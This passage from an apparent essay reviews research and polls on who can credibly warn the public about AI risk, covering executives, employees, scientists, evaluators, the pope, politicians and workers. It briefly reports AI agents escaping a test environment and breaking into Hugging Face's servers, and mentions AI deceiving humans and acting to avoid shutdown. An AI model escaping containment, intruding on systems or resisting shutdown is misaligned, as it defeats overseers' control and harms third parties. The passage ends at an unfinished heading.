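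*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, disputes the claim that the warnings produced the boom in AI investment. ChatGPT may have increased investment, and the rapid development that followed may have increased concern about existential risk. The paper adds that greater investment would not necessarily distract anyone from present harms. It also points to agreements at OpenAI that seem to have discouraged discussion of any kind of harm, which would make little sense if the company wanted to use talk of extinction as a distraction. However, a company might welcome vague talk of its product's power and still dislike specific criticism from its staff. The paper accepts that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could draw attention away from present harms.

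Whether warnings distract ordinary people is easier to test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms (such as bias and misinformation) or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed between groups in topic but not in style.

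Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently make people less worried about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the third experiment, which was larger. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

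In the experiments, the average reader moved towards the warning, which counts against the idea that people generally react defensively to frightening claims about AI. But the headlines were unsigned and written in a newspaper's style, so nobody's reputation was at stake, and the experiments recorded only immediate reactions.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the finding as evidence against distraction in individuals but notes that it doesn't settle what happens to research funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. This is the more serious form of the critics' objection, because a regulator with ten inspectors has to decide where to send them, even if voters can worry about extinction and biased hiring software at the same time.

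### Jobs, children and extinction

A believable warning can also fail to move anyone to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which messages about AI would make Americans most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 people about 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

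Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Messages about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk did worst. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, though it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

This method measures preferences among the messages and cannot show how well any of them works. One theme would still have come last even if all 18 messages had moved people to act. The ranking also depends on which few messages represented each theme. One poorly received message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, lowered the average for mental health, while the other two on that theme scored about zero. Three different messages on existential risk might have done better.

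Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for campaign and policy organisations, offer three explanations for the weak result: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and cannot connect an AI takeover to anything in their own lives. The team acknowledges having no direct experimental evidence for these explanations in the case of AI. The health research makes the first look doubtful. Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 248 studies, 89 of which used messages that mentioned death, and the predictions they tested about how such messages would differ from other fear appeals did not hold up. Lack of personal connection seems more plausible, since a parent can much more easily picture a child becoming attached to a chatbot than a machine taking over the world.

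Trippenbach and colleagues still want to address catastrophic risks. They propose mobilising people over jobs and children, then pressing for rules, such as safety tests before release and independent audits, that would also help with larger dangers. They admit that the campaign could stall at narrow measures like age limits for chatbots. It could also make people suspect the campaigners' motives, which it was meant to avoid. Under the TCC model, people tend to distrust those who seem to hide their aims, so a campaigner who talks about children to win controls on superhuman AI would do well to mention both.

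Although existential risk ranked poorly, Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which about 60% of Americans were concerned about losing control of AI. Most adults in the AP-NORC poll also wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority. People can worry about a risk or support a policy without finding it the most urgent reason to sign a petition.

### The cost of keeping quiet

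Price's reply to *Nature* starts from a rule of risk management: the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms follow this rule when they treat many healthy people as possible heart attack patients to avoid missing a real one. Criminal courts do the reverse, because their priority is to avoid convicting an innocent person. Price thinks existential risk from AI calls for the emergency room's approach, so anyone who wants to set it aside, even an expert, should have to meet a very high standard of proof.

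If a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $1 billion, it is worth taking whenever the chance of the loss exceeds 0.1%. At that threshold, 999 of every 1,000 alarms will, on average, lead to precautions that turn out to have been unnecessary. A sensible policy on severe hazards can therefore produce the long record of false alarms that seems to make people stop listening.

One objection to Price's rule is that anyone could demand attention by inventing a big enough disaster. Price answers that decision-makers have to rely on the expertise of those raising the concern, and that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of human-level AI leading to an outcome such as extinction. But experts disagree about such figures, and there is no record of past cases to check them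 against. Price's rule is also not a full answer to critics who think the warnings themselves do harm by attracting investment or diverting regulators, because that harm would have to be included in the calculation too.

People who play down a real danger can lose credibility faster than people who exaggerate one. If a forecaster puts the yearly risk of a disaster at 1% and is suspected of hiding a 10% risk, a single disaster should cut the odds that the forecaster is honest to a tenth of what they were. If a forecaster says 10% and is suspected of exaggerating a 1% risk, a year without a disaster should cut those odds by only 9%. British ministers who had vouched for the safety of beef lost credibility this way in 1996, during the BSE crisis.

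Six months before the *Challenger* launch, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the shuttle's booster rockets, warned his managers in a memo of "a catastrophe of the highest order". The night before the launch, he and his colleagues argued for hours that the cold made flying too dangerous. A NASA official asked, "When do you want me to launch—next April?" The company's managers overruled the engineers, and seven people died. Price recommends treating irritation with a messenger as a danger sign, because safety experts often have to tell people things they do not want to hear.

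None of this gives a speaker a reason to exaggerate. Under Price's rule, a 5% danger can justify action even when the speaker describes it as 5%. If nothing happens, a speaker who gave an honest figure can also point to it as an explanation, provided the audience heard it.

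## Whom do people believe about the risks of AI?

An honest estimate of a danger helps the public only if people believe whoever gives it. Some of the best-known people who warn about AI lead the companies that build it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of American adults released on 30 September, found that 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Of all respondents, 45% had no trust in them and only 3% had a lot.

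The same poll found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 86% wanted AI companies to be required to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Since 73% were concerned and 74% were distrustful, at least 47% of Americans must be both.

The poll does not show whether people believed the executives' warnings. In most studies of other hazards, people who trust a technology's managers see less risk in it, so distrust of AI companies may itself make people worry. People may also have heard warnings from someone else. Or they may distrust executives in general but believe them on this point, because a company seems to have little reason to frighten its customers.

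Many of the concerned people may also have been thinking of human misuse. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming it.

### How the question changes the answer

Survey figures for trust in AI companies vary widely because the questions differ. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* asked 5,410 adults in August 2024 how confident they were that companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, had the pollster YouGov ask 51,993 Americans in late 2025 whom they trusted to make decisions about AI. Harici's *US public trust in artificial intelligence drops* describes a 2026 survey by Bentley University and Gallup about businesses that use AI.

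| Survey | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, August 2024 | Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% |
| Anthropic, November–December 2025 | Trust AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used | 15% |
| Bentley–Gallup, 2026 | Do not trust businesses at all to use AI responsibly | 31% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies | 74% |

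The rise from 59% to 74% is therefore not good evidence that trust fell between 2024 and 2026. People may have more confidence in "companies", which could include their own employer, than in a few famous executives.

The answers a survey offers also affect its results. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys of opinion on AI and found that many people choose a middle option if they can. In a recent Pew survey, 37% did so, while 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. Quinnipiac reported no middle answer to its question about AI's effect on daily life, and 34% expected more good than harm. But negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys, so the wording affects the size of the gap more than its direction.

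### Where people would look for guidance

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on AI, commissioned a survey with more direct questions about sources of information. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports the answers of 2,000 American adults, interviewed between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents most trusted AI researchers at universities for guidance on AI safety, followed by international bodies, AI researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists, while one in five trusted nobody.

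Among people who were very concerned about AI's long-term impact, 30% trusted nobody, so they are not an easy audience for people who warn about AI. The share who trusted nobody was also high among people who had never used AI (35%) and among conservatives (29%).

The survey also scored people on how much they knew about what AI can already do. The lowest-scoring 15% trusted company executives and engineers as much as researchers at non-profits. Those who scored highest trusted university researchers most, but 26% of them trusted nobody. The highest scorers were also more worried about the risks, partly because people gained points for knowing that AI can deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down, which are reasons to worry.

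A campaign group has an interest in finding that people want guidance from independent researchers, especially those at non-profits. But Anthropic's survey produced a similar ranking, although the company would presumably have preferred AI companies to do better. Independent experts came first with 43%, followed by the federal government and international bodies with 20% each, state and local government with 19%, and AI companies last with 15%. Sponsors with such different interests are unlikely to have biased their surveys in the same direction. They do share one interest, since Anthropic also advocates mandatory independent testing of the most advanced models, and distrust of companies helps the case for it.

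However, Anthropic's figures show that coming first can mean little. Even independent experts had the trust of fewer than half of Americans.

### AI scientists and other scientists

People who trust scientists in general do not necessarily trust scientists who work on AI. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) used national surveys to compare views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. Participants rated each group on 13 statements, from 1 to 5. The table shows some of the averages, where higher numbers are more favourable. The climate figures come from 1,538 people in November 2023, and the others from 1,716 people in February 2025.

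| Quality | AI scientists | Scientists in general | Climate scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |

Walter and colleagues stress unintended consequences, on which AI scientists had their lowest score. But AI scientists trailed scientists in general by just as much on shared values as on unintended consequences, and by slightly more on trustworthiness. The gap on competence was only about half as large. The public apparently thinks AI scientists are competent but is less sure that they work for the public's benefit.

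The average trustworthiness rating of 2.97 for "AI scientists" may combine very different ratings for university and company researchers. Suppose half of the participants imagined a university researcher and rated her at 3.56, like any other scientist. The other half would then have to rate a company researcher at only 2.38 to produce that average. If the public does make this distinction, a university researcher who warns about AI would lose little credibility for studying it.

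Political ideology made much less difference to views of AI scientists than to views of climate scientists. Liberals rated climate scientists 1.32 points higher than conservatives did, but AI scientists only 0.28 points higher. These figures predate the wider party differences of autumn 2026, when YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious.

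Trust in science seems to have little to do with how risky people think AI is. For *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 for the University of Wisconsin–Madison. They note that Democrats and Republicans differ in how much they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind, but similar shares of both parties saw AI as risky. They also grouped people by how much authority they gave science, based on a combined measure of trust in scientific knowledge, deference to scientists in public decisions and belief that science benefits society.

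About 75% of people who gave science the most authority supported AI research, compared with 50% of those who gave it the least. But the two groups were almost equally likely to think AI very or extremely risky for society (48% and 53%). One possible reason is that scientists both promote AI and warn about it, so people who trust them hear both messages.

### Experts who disagree about the companies

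Pew also surveyed 1,013 AI experts who had written papers for or spoken at AI conferences. Of those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

Industry experts may know more about their employers' precautions, or they may be reluctant to think badly of their employers. People who distrust AI companies may also choose not to work for one. The public cannot easily tell which explanation is right, but the doubt expressed by the 39% is informative in any case because it seems to go against their interest, like a manufacturer's warning about its own pesticide.

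The experts were also much more optimistic about AI overall, with 56% expecting it to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. People who turn to AI researchers for guidance may therefore find them more reassuring than they expect. The same researchers could still warn of a catastrophe, since a person can expect AI to do good overall and also think there is a 5% chance of disaster.

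### Doubts about motives and doubts about competence

In the TCC model's terms, complaints about AI companies mostly concern values. People do not seem to think the companies are bad at building AI. In Anthropic's survey, 75% thought AI was at least as good as humans at research. But in an earlier Quinnipiac poll, described in TechRadar's *Most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast*, 76% thought businesses were not transparent enough about AI. One of Pew's interviewees, an expert at a private company, doubted that responsibility was a major factor in companies' decisions about what to release and how quickly.

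Complaints about government more often concern its ability. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. A university expert told Pew that members of Congress "don't understand it at all". Yet the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 1,320 adults in June and July, found that 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. People who objected mainly to the government's aims would probably not want it to do more.

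Americans' trust in what the government tells them, however, depends on their values. The AP-NORC Center's *New AP-NORC, USAFacts study finds Americans’ trust in government information has declined* (2026) reports that 44% of adults had at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, this share rose from 26% to 49% among Republicans and fell from 72% to 41% among Democrats. A decline in the agencies' competence could explain the Democrats' loss of trust but not the Republicans' gain. Members of the president's party would probably trust a federal agency's warnings about AI more than members of the other party would.

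What an institution could do about distrust depends on whether people doubt its competence or its motives. A government that doubters consider incompetent could hire people who understand AI and show that its rules work. Even if an AI company published an excellent safety record, people might still suspect that it would drop its precautions if they became expensive. Independent standards would partly address that suspicion, because people would no longer have to rely on the company's intentions. That may be why so many people support them.

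### Britain and other countries

British surveys also find that trust in scientists depends on who employs them. Times Higher Education's *Public losing trust in scientists, finds major UK poll* reports that 87% of people trusted scientists, researchers and engineers at universities to follow rules and regulations, compared with 69% for those working for the government and 48% for those at private companies. The figure for private companies was 57% six years earlier. These questions covered all fields of science and measured trust in scientists' honesty more than in their skill. A 2025–26 survey by DSIT, the British government's science and technology department, found that 73% of adults wanted scientists to take an active role in informing public policy debates.

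The British, like Americans, want their government to do more about AI even though they doubt its ability to manage it. *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) surveyed 2,911 adults and held five focus groups. According to Diffusion, which published the study, 80% did not trust the government to manage AI, but 85% wanted it to take stronger action. A former teacher in Lancashire expressed doubt about motives, saying of AI, "It's for those people up there. It's not for us."

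In Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026), 37% of Britons trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data, compared with an average of 47% across 32 countries. That average is a poor guide to whether people in the rest of Europe or in Asia would believe a company's warning about catastrophe, because it combines very different countries and the question was about data.

### What stated trust cannot predict

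People are not always more persuaded by the sources they say they trust more. In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues on AI's energy use, people trusted scientists much more than the news media, but the two were about equally persuasive. In the study by Twyman and colleagues, by contrast, students followed the more accurate adviser somewhat more than their own ratings suggested.

Survey respondents judge types of people, but a real warning comes from a particular person. The label "independent expert" is flattering because it implies that the speaker is honest and knowledgeable. A real expert has an employer and perhaps a political reputation, and opponents will question whether he or she is independent.

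People also have to hear a source before they can believe it. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, people got most of their information about AI from social media, traditional news media and science communicators. University researchers may be the most trusted source, but many people will hear of their work only through a journalist's summary or a stranger's post.

Survey questions about who should govern AI are an even weaker guide to whose warnings people believe. Anthropic's 15% is the share who trust AI companies to make decisions, and someone outside that group might still be alarmed if a company said it had lost control of a model. Rainey Center's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* found that voters thought tech chief executives should stay out of politics, by 54% to 15%. A voter with that opinion can still want to hear what an executive knows about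 a dangerous product.

A more useful survey would ask about warnings and reassurances separately. It could ask half the participants how their worry would change if the head of an AI company said the latest models were dangerous, and the other half how it would change if the same person said the models were safe. If people judge executives as they might judge a pesticide manufacturer, the warning should have a much larger effect than the reassurance. If they think executives exaggerate the danger to impress investors, neither statement should have much effect.

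## Who could credibly warn the public about AI?

Anyone who wants to warn the public about AI has to choose speakers, each with an employer, a history and opponents. Some candidates build AI, some test it, and others have no technical knowledge but share the audience's worries. The table compares them on the qualities that affect a speaker's credibility when warning about other hazards.

| Candidate | Expertise | Apparent interest | Values shared with the audience | Evidence of effect on views of AI |
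|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | High | Ambiguous | Few, to most people | Focus groups |
| Current and former employees | High and first-hand | Loyalty or grievance | Little known | Indirect |
| Academic scientists | High | Modest | Uncertain | Experiment with a news article as the alternative |
| Independent evaluators | High | Need companies' cooperation | Little known | Indirect |
| Government institutes | High | Answer to politicians | Depend on who governs | Indirect |
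| Religious leaders | Moral, not technical | Small | Many, to believers and some others | Polls of unsigned statements |
| Politicians | Usually low | Votes | Many, within their party | Polls of unsigned statements |
| Workers and parents | First-hand, on present harms | Same as the audience's | Many | Indirect |

### Is a company's warning a confession or an advertisement?

A warning from the head of an AI company hurts the company if it invites regulation and lawsuits or makes customers nervous, but helps it if it convinces investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful or persuades governments to adopt rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Ojha describes the suspicion that such warnings are self-serving as a familiar response to essays by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Ojha rejects that suspicion and sees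 Amodei as someone who feels obliged to describe what is coming.

Elon Musk has spoken of a 20% chance of annihilation, and Amodei of a 25% chance that things go very badly. A column in The Blaze, a conservative outlet, argues that to the average voter such warnings can sound like Russian roulette in which "the people loading the cylinder are asking to be trusted".

In the pesticide example, a warning raised a parent's belief in the danger from 10% to 70% if it came from the manufacturer, but only to 19% if it came from the campaign group. Suppose a listener thinks a chief executive is equally likely to behave like the manufacturer or the campaign group. The listener would then expect a warning 75% of the time if there were a danger and 25% if there were none, so a warning should raise their belief from 10% to 25%. That is much closer to 19% than to 70% because executives who use warnings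 as advertisements would produce nearly all the false alarms.

A specific admission is harder to mistake for an advertisement than a general warning. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that some of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). Few customers want a system that its maker failed to contain, even if the news suggested that the agents were capable. OpenAI may also have had little choice but to disclose the break-in, since Hugging Face could have done so first.

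### The training delay at Anthropic

Actions can also help people tell a confession from an advertisement, if they require a sacrifice that an insincere company would be unwilling to make. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first main stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended). Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

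Forecasters thought the delay would make little difference to when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the true figure may be slightly higher. Anthropic's other research continued during the delay. Lifland expects a larger effect from another Anthropic promise, which is to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making future models more capable. If Anthropic kept this promise while AI took over AI research, it would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks.

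In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers even the slowdown Anthropic is willing to make hopelessly inadequate. He compares it to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when the only safe choice is to stop.

These objections are about safety, but Amodei's credibility depends more on what the delay cost Anthropic. An expensive delay would suggest that he means his warnings, even if the delay did little to reduce the danger. Suppose a sincere executive would order such a delay 60% of the time and an insincere one 30%. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that Amodei was sincere should then raise that estimate to 67%. If delays cost little, or impress investors, an insincere executive might order one 50% of the time, and the estimate should rise only to 55%.

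Outsiders cannot easily judge how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. Investors may not have been welcoming the delay, since share prices move for many reasons and Amodei also proposed new laws in the same essay. But the rise makes it harder to present the delay as a sacrifice. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), however, argues that Anthropic has made other sacrifices, including moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety.

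Anthropic's shares began trading less than two weeks before the announcement. In September, Karpf (2026) had argued in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest could not be aligned, and that Amodei was "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". Delaying the IPO would have been a clearer signal than delaying a training run, because the public could have seen what the company was giving up.

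### Employees who speak out

Employees know things about AI companies that outsiders do not, and they can speak together. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published in July and signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, warns of a real risk that AI will advance faster than people can understand or control it. It asks the United States government to support an international effort to develop the means to deliberately slow AI progress.

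Nobody can easily dismiss so many current employees as bitter, and no company could fire them all. But their request is fairly comfortable for their employers, because it would affect every company and none would have to slow down alone. It therefore reveals less than an employee's criticism of their own company would.

People who criticize their own employer face a different suspicion. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to Chan, the company said an investigation found that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details.

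The three accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, although talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

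The public cannot tell from these accounts who is right. OpenAI has an interest in seeming to tolerate dissent, and the researchers have an interest in defending their reputations. The evidence that could settle the matter may be information the company considers too sensitive to release.

An accusation that someone is speaking out of grievance is easier to assess when there is a record of what they said before the dispute. Resentment at being fired cannot explain a warning given months earlier. Boisjoly's memo was convincing after the *Challenger* disaster partly because he wrote it months before the launch. An AI researcher who put a concern in writing while still on good terms with the company would have similar protection against the accusation.

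The researchers also feared that the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly. If so, the public should take less comfort from employees' silence. Suppose employees who saw a serious danger would speak out 80% of the time. A listener who put the chance of such a danger at 10% should then lower it to about 2% after hearing nothing. If fear of dismissal cut the 80% to 20%, the listener should lower the estimate only to about 8%.

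### Scientists outside the companies

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio helped develop the methods behind modern AI, and both now warn that it could lead to human extinction. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely. A scientist who criticises the results of his life's work is an unexpected messenger, at least the first time people hear the criticism. University researchers also rank first in surveys of whom people trust for guidance on AI safety.

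Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have warned that AI could cause human extinction, but Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with them for work on neural networks, has dismissed such fears. Most people have no way to decide who is right. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs, partly addresses this problem. About 100 experts contribute to it, and some 30 countries have nominated advisers. It describes where experts agree and disagree, and it does not recommend policies.

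Agreement among such a varied group is better evidence than one famous scientist's opinion. But when a document is long, cautious and written for governments, someone else has to bring it to the public. The climate record is discouraging, since publicising the science had very little effect on Americans' concern between 2002 and 2010.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports an experiment that came close to comparing individual scientists' warnings. Researchers randomly assigned AI experts to read a passage by Stuart Russell, the author of a leading AI textbook, one by the technologist Bill Joy, one by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. Each author made a different argument, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the author's name from the effect of the text. AI experts'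 responses are also a poor guide to how the public would respond.

A longer argument may persuade some people new to the topic, whoever delivers it. In March 2026, 89 people answered the same questions before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the danger of superhuman AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the topic, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimate and none raised it.

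Persuasion research would predict this pattern, because people without settled opinions are easier to persuade. But the audience had chosen to attend and was already unusually worried, and there was no comparison group. The event included a talk and a two-sided conversation, so the speakers' reputations were only one of many possible influences.

### Independent evaluators and government institutes

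METR and similar organisations can examine AI systems in ways that most university scientists cannot. OpenAI let METR investigate the Hugging Face incident, which gave the public an account that did not depend entirely on the company's own. Chan reports that METR published its detailed findings in late August 2026.

Evaluators do not sell the systems they test, but they need companies to give them access. An evaluator may lose that access if it embarrasses a company, or lose the public's trust if it seems too friendly. If Korbak's account of his dismissal is correct, talking to an evaluator can also be risky for a company's staff. Karpf also objects to relying on METR to monitor Anthropic, arguing that banking regulators are effective because the government can impose serious penalties, which a private monitor cannot do.

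A government institute could warn the public about AI if legislators gave it the power to do so. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute already tests advanced models, and a similar body could tell the public which ones had failed. Its warnings would be more believable if it also published favourable results and had a record that people could check. But ministers who want AI investment might press it to soften bad news. In the United States, the people who trust it might change with the presidency, as has happened with trust in federal information.

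Few voters have probably heard of any of these bodies. In the TCC model's terms, people do not yet know enough about them to judge their values or their performance. Evaluators may therefore influence the public mostly by giving better-known speakers something reliable to cite.

### The pope and the words without the pope

On 25 May 2026, Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica humanitas*, an encyclical (a letter on Church teaching) about AI. He warned that the AI race could become a new Tower of Babel, concentrating power and weakening truth, according to Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026). His message spread well beyond Catholics. Associated Press' *'Love My Woke Pope'* (2026) describes a meme account with more than three million followers that posted about the pope's call to "disarm" AI and ended the caption with "I'm not even Catholic".

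Pope Leo is more popular than most people who warn about AI. In a poll taken just after the encyclical, the share of Americans who viewed him favourably was 37 percentage points higher than the share who viewed him unfavourably, according to the National Catholic Reporter. For President Trump, the unfavourable share was 17 points higher.

In that poll, YouGov also presented some of the pope's ideas without naming him, and 83% of Americans agreed that AI cannot know what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean. People agreed with his ideas at similar rates whether they liked or disliked him. By contrast, 22% agreed with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that if anybody builds artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die, and 50% disagreed.

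*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a survey for the Institute for Family Studies, which favours regulating AI. The survey showed voters statements by public figures without naming the speakers. The pope's call for AI developers to "cultivate moral discernment" had the most support, with 60% agreeing. 44% agreed with a statement by Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, that AI works against "the working man". 32% agreed and 31% disagreed with a statement by the investor Marc Andreessen that AI is perhaps the best thing civilisation has created.

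Neither survey named the speakers, so both measured how appealing the words were. Naming the speakers to a random half of the respondents would have shown how much the pope's or Senator Hawley's name affected the answers. Hawley's name might well have made the message more appealing to Republicans and less appealing to Democrats.

The results also do not show that the pope could persuade people that AI threatens human survival. People can easily agree that engineers should have morals, but accepting that their work may kill everyone is much harder. Military leaders persuaded Americans that climate change threatened national security, but hardly changed their other views on the climate. Similarly, people may believe a pope about dignity and work but doubt what he says about software's capabilities.

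Technical experts could help warn the public about AI. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, helped present the pope's first encyclical (*Pope elevates AI ethics to a religious imperative with first encyclical*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). But his involvement may lead people who distrust AI companies to wonder whose message they are hearing.

### Politicians from opposed camps and mixed lists

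A politician who warns about AI without support from the other party may persuade one party's supporters and antagonise the other's. A joint warning from both parties gives neither side's supporters a partisan reason to reject it. In the international COVID-19 experiment, policies from coalitions of left and right had broader support than policies from one side.

The October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* applied this idea widely. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist; Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser; and Prince Harry.

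Such a list adds little evidence of danger if Bannon, Rice and the prince all learned about superintelligence from the same few researchers. But conservatives who see Bannon's name may learn that worrying about AI does not mean joining the other side, as may liberals who see Rice's.

The mixture of people on the list could also backfire, because every reader can find someone on it to dislike. An experiment could test whether people notice the ally or the opponent first. Readers may also be suspicious of the organisers of such lists, since a campaign group, the Future of Life Institute, organised this one.

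### Workers and parents

Workers and parents are the candidates most like the audience. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he could picture "a train of self-driving trucks 24/7" on the interstate, doing work like his own. Theusch has an interest in keeping his job, but many listeners share that interest and are unlikely to hold it against him. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 41% of employed people (50% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans) were somewhat or very worried about losing their job or working hours to AI.

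The parent of a teenage girl told Toscano and Stone that ChatGPT had acted like a best friend to the girl and convinced her to hate her family. The parent saw her change at home and can describe that without technical training, although a listener may wonder whether the chatbot caused it.

First-hand experience gives workers and parents authority on present harms. It does not help a truck driver explain how a future system might escape human control, and a campaign that asks him to would waste what makes him believable. Messages about jobs and children do well anyway, so it would be hard to tell how much a worker or parent added.

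### Executives' warnings and a real incident

The research firm Engagious came closest to testing company leaders' warnings about catastrophe. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants listen to a message and turn a dial to show their reaction as they hear it.

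In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Amodei and Sam Altman had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Both groups supported the six policies in the script, including government testing and a way to switch AI off in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

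After more details of the Hugging Face incident emerged, Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of it for the second round, on 13 and 20 August. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. The firm reports a "sizable persuasive effect" on both conservatives and liberals, who no longer saw future dangers as implausible scaremongering. Conservatives became grudgingly willing to accept regulation, though they still preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general.

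The comparison is weak evidence about messengers. The groups were small, and the researchers did not randomly assign people to scripts. Besides removing the executives, the second script added a real event, openly acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. The executives might have done just as well if they had described the incident.

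Belief in the account of the incident also depended partly on trust in its source, because participants could not inspect Hugging Face's servers. But OpenAI had admitted what its agents did, so a sceptic could not dismiss the story as something the company's critics had made up.

### How to test the candidates

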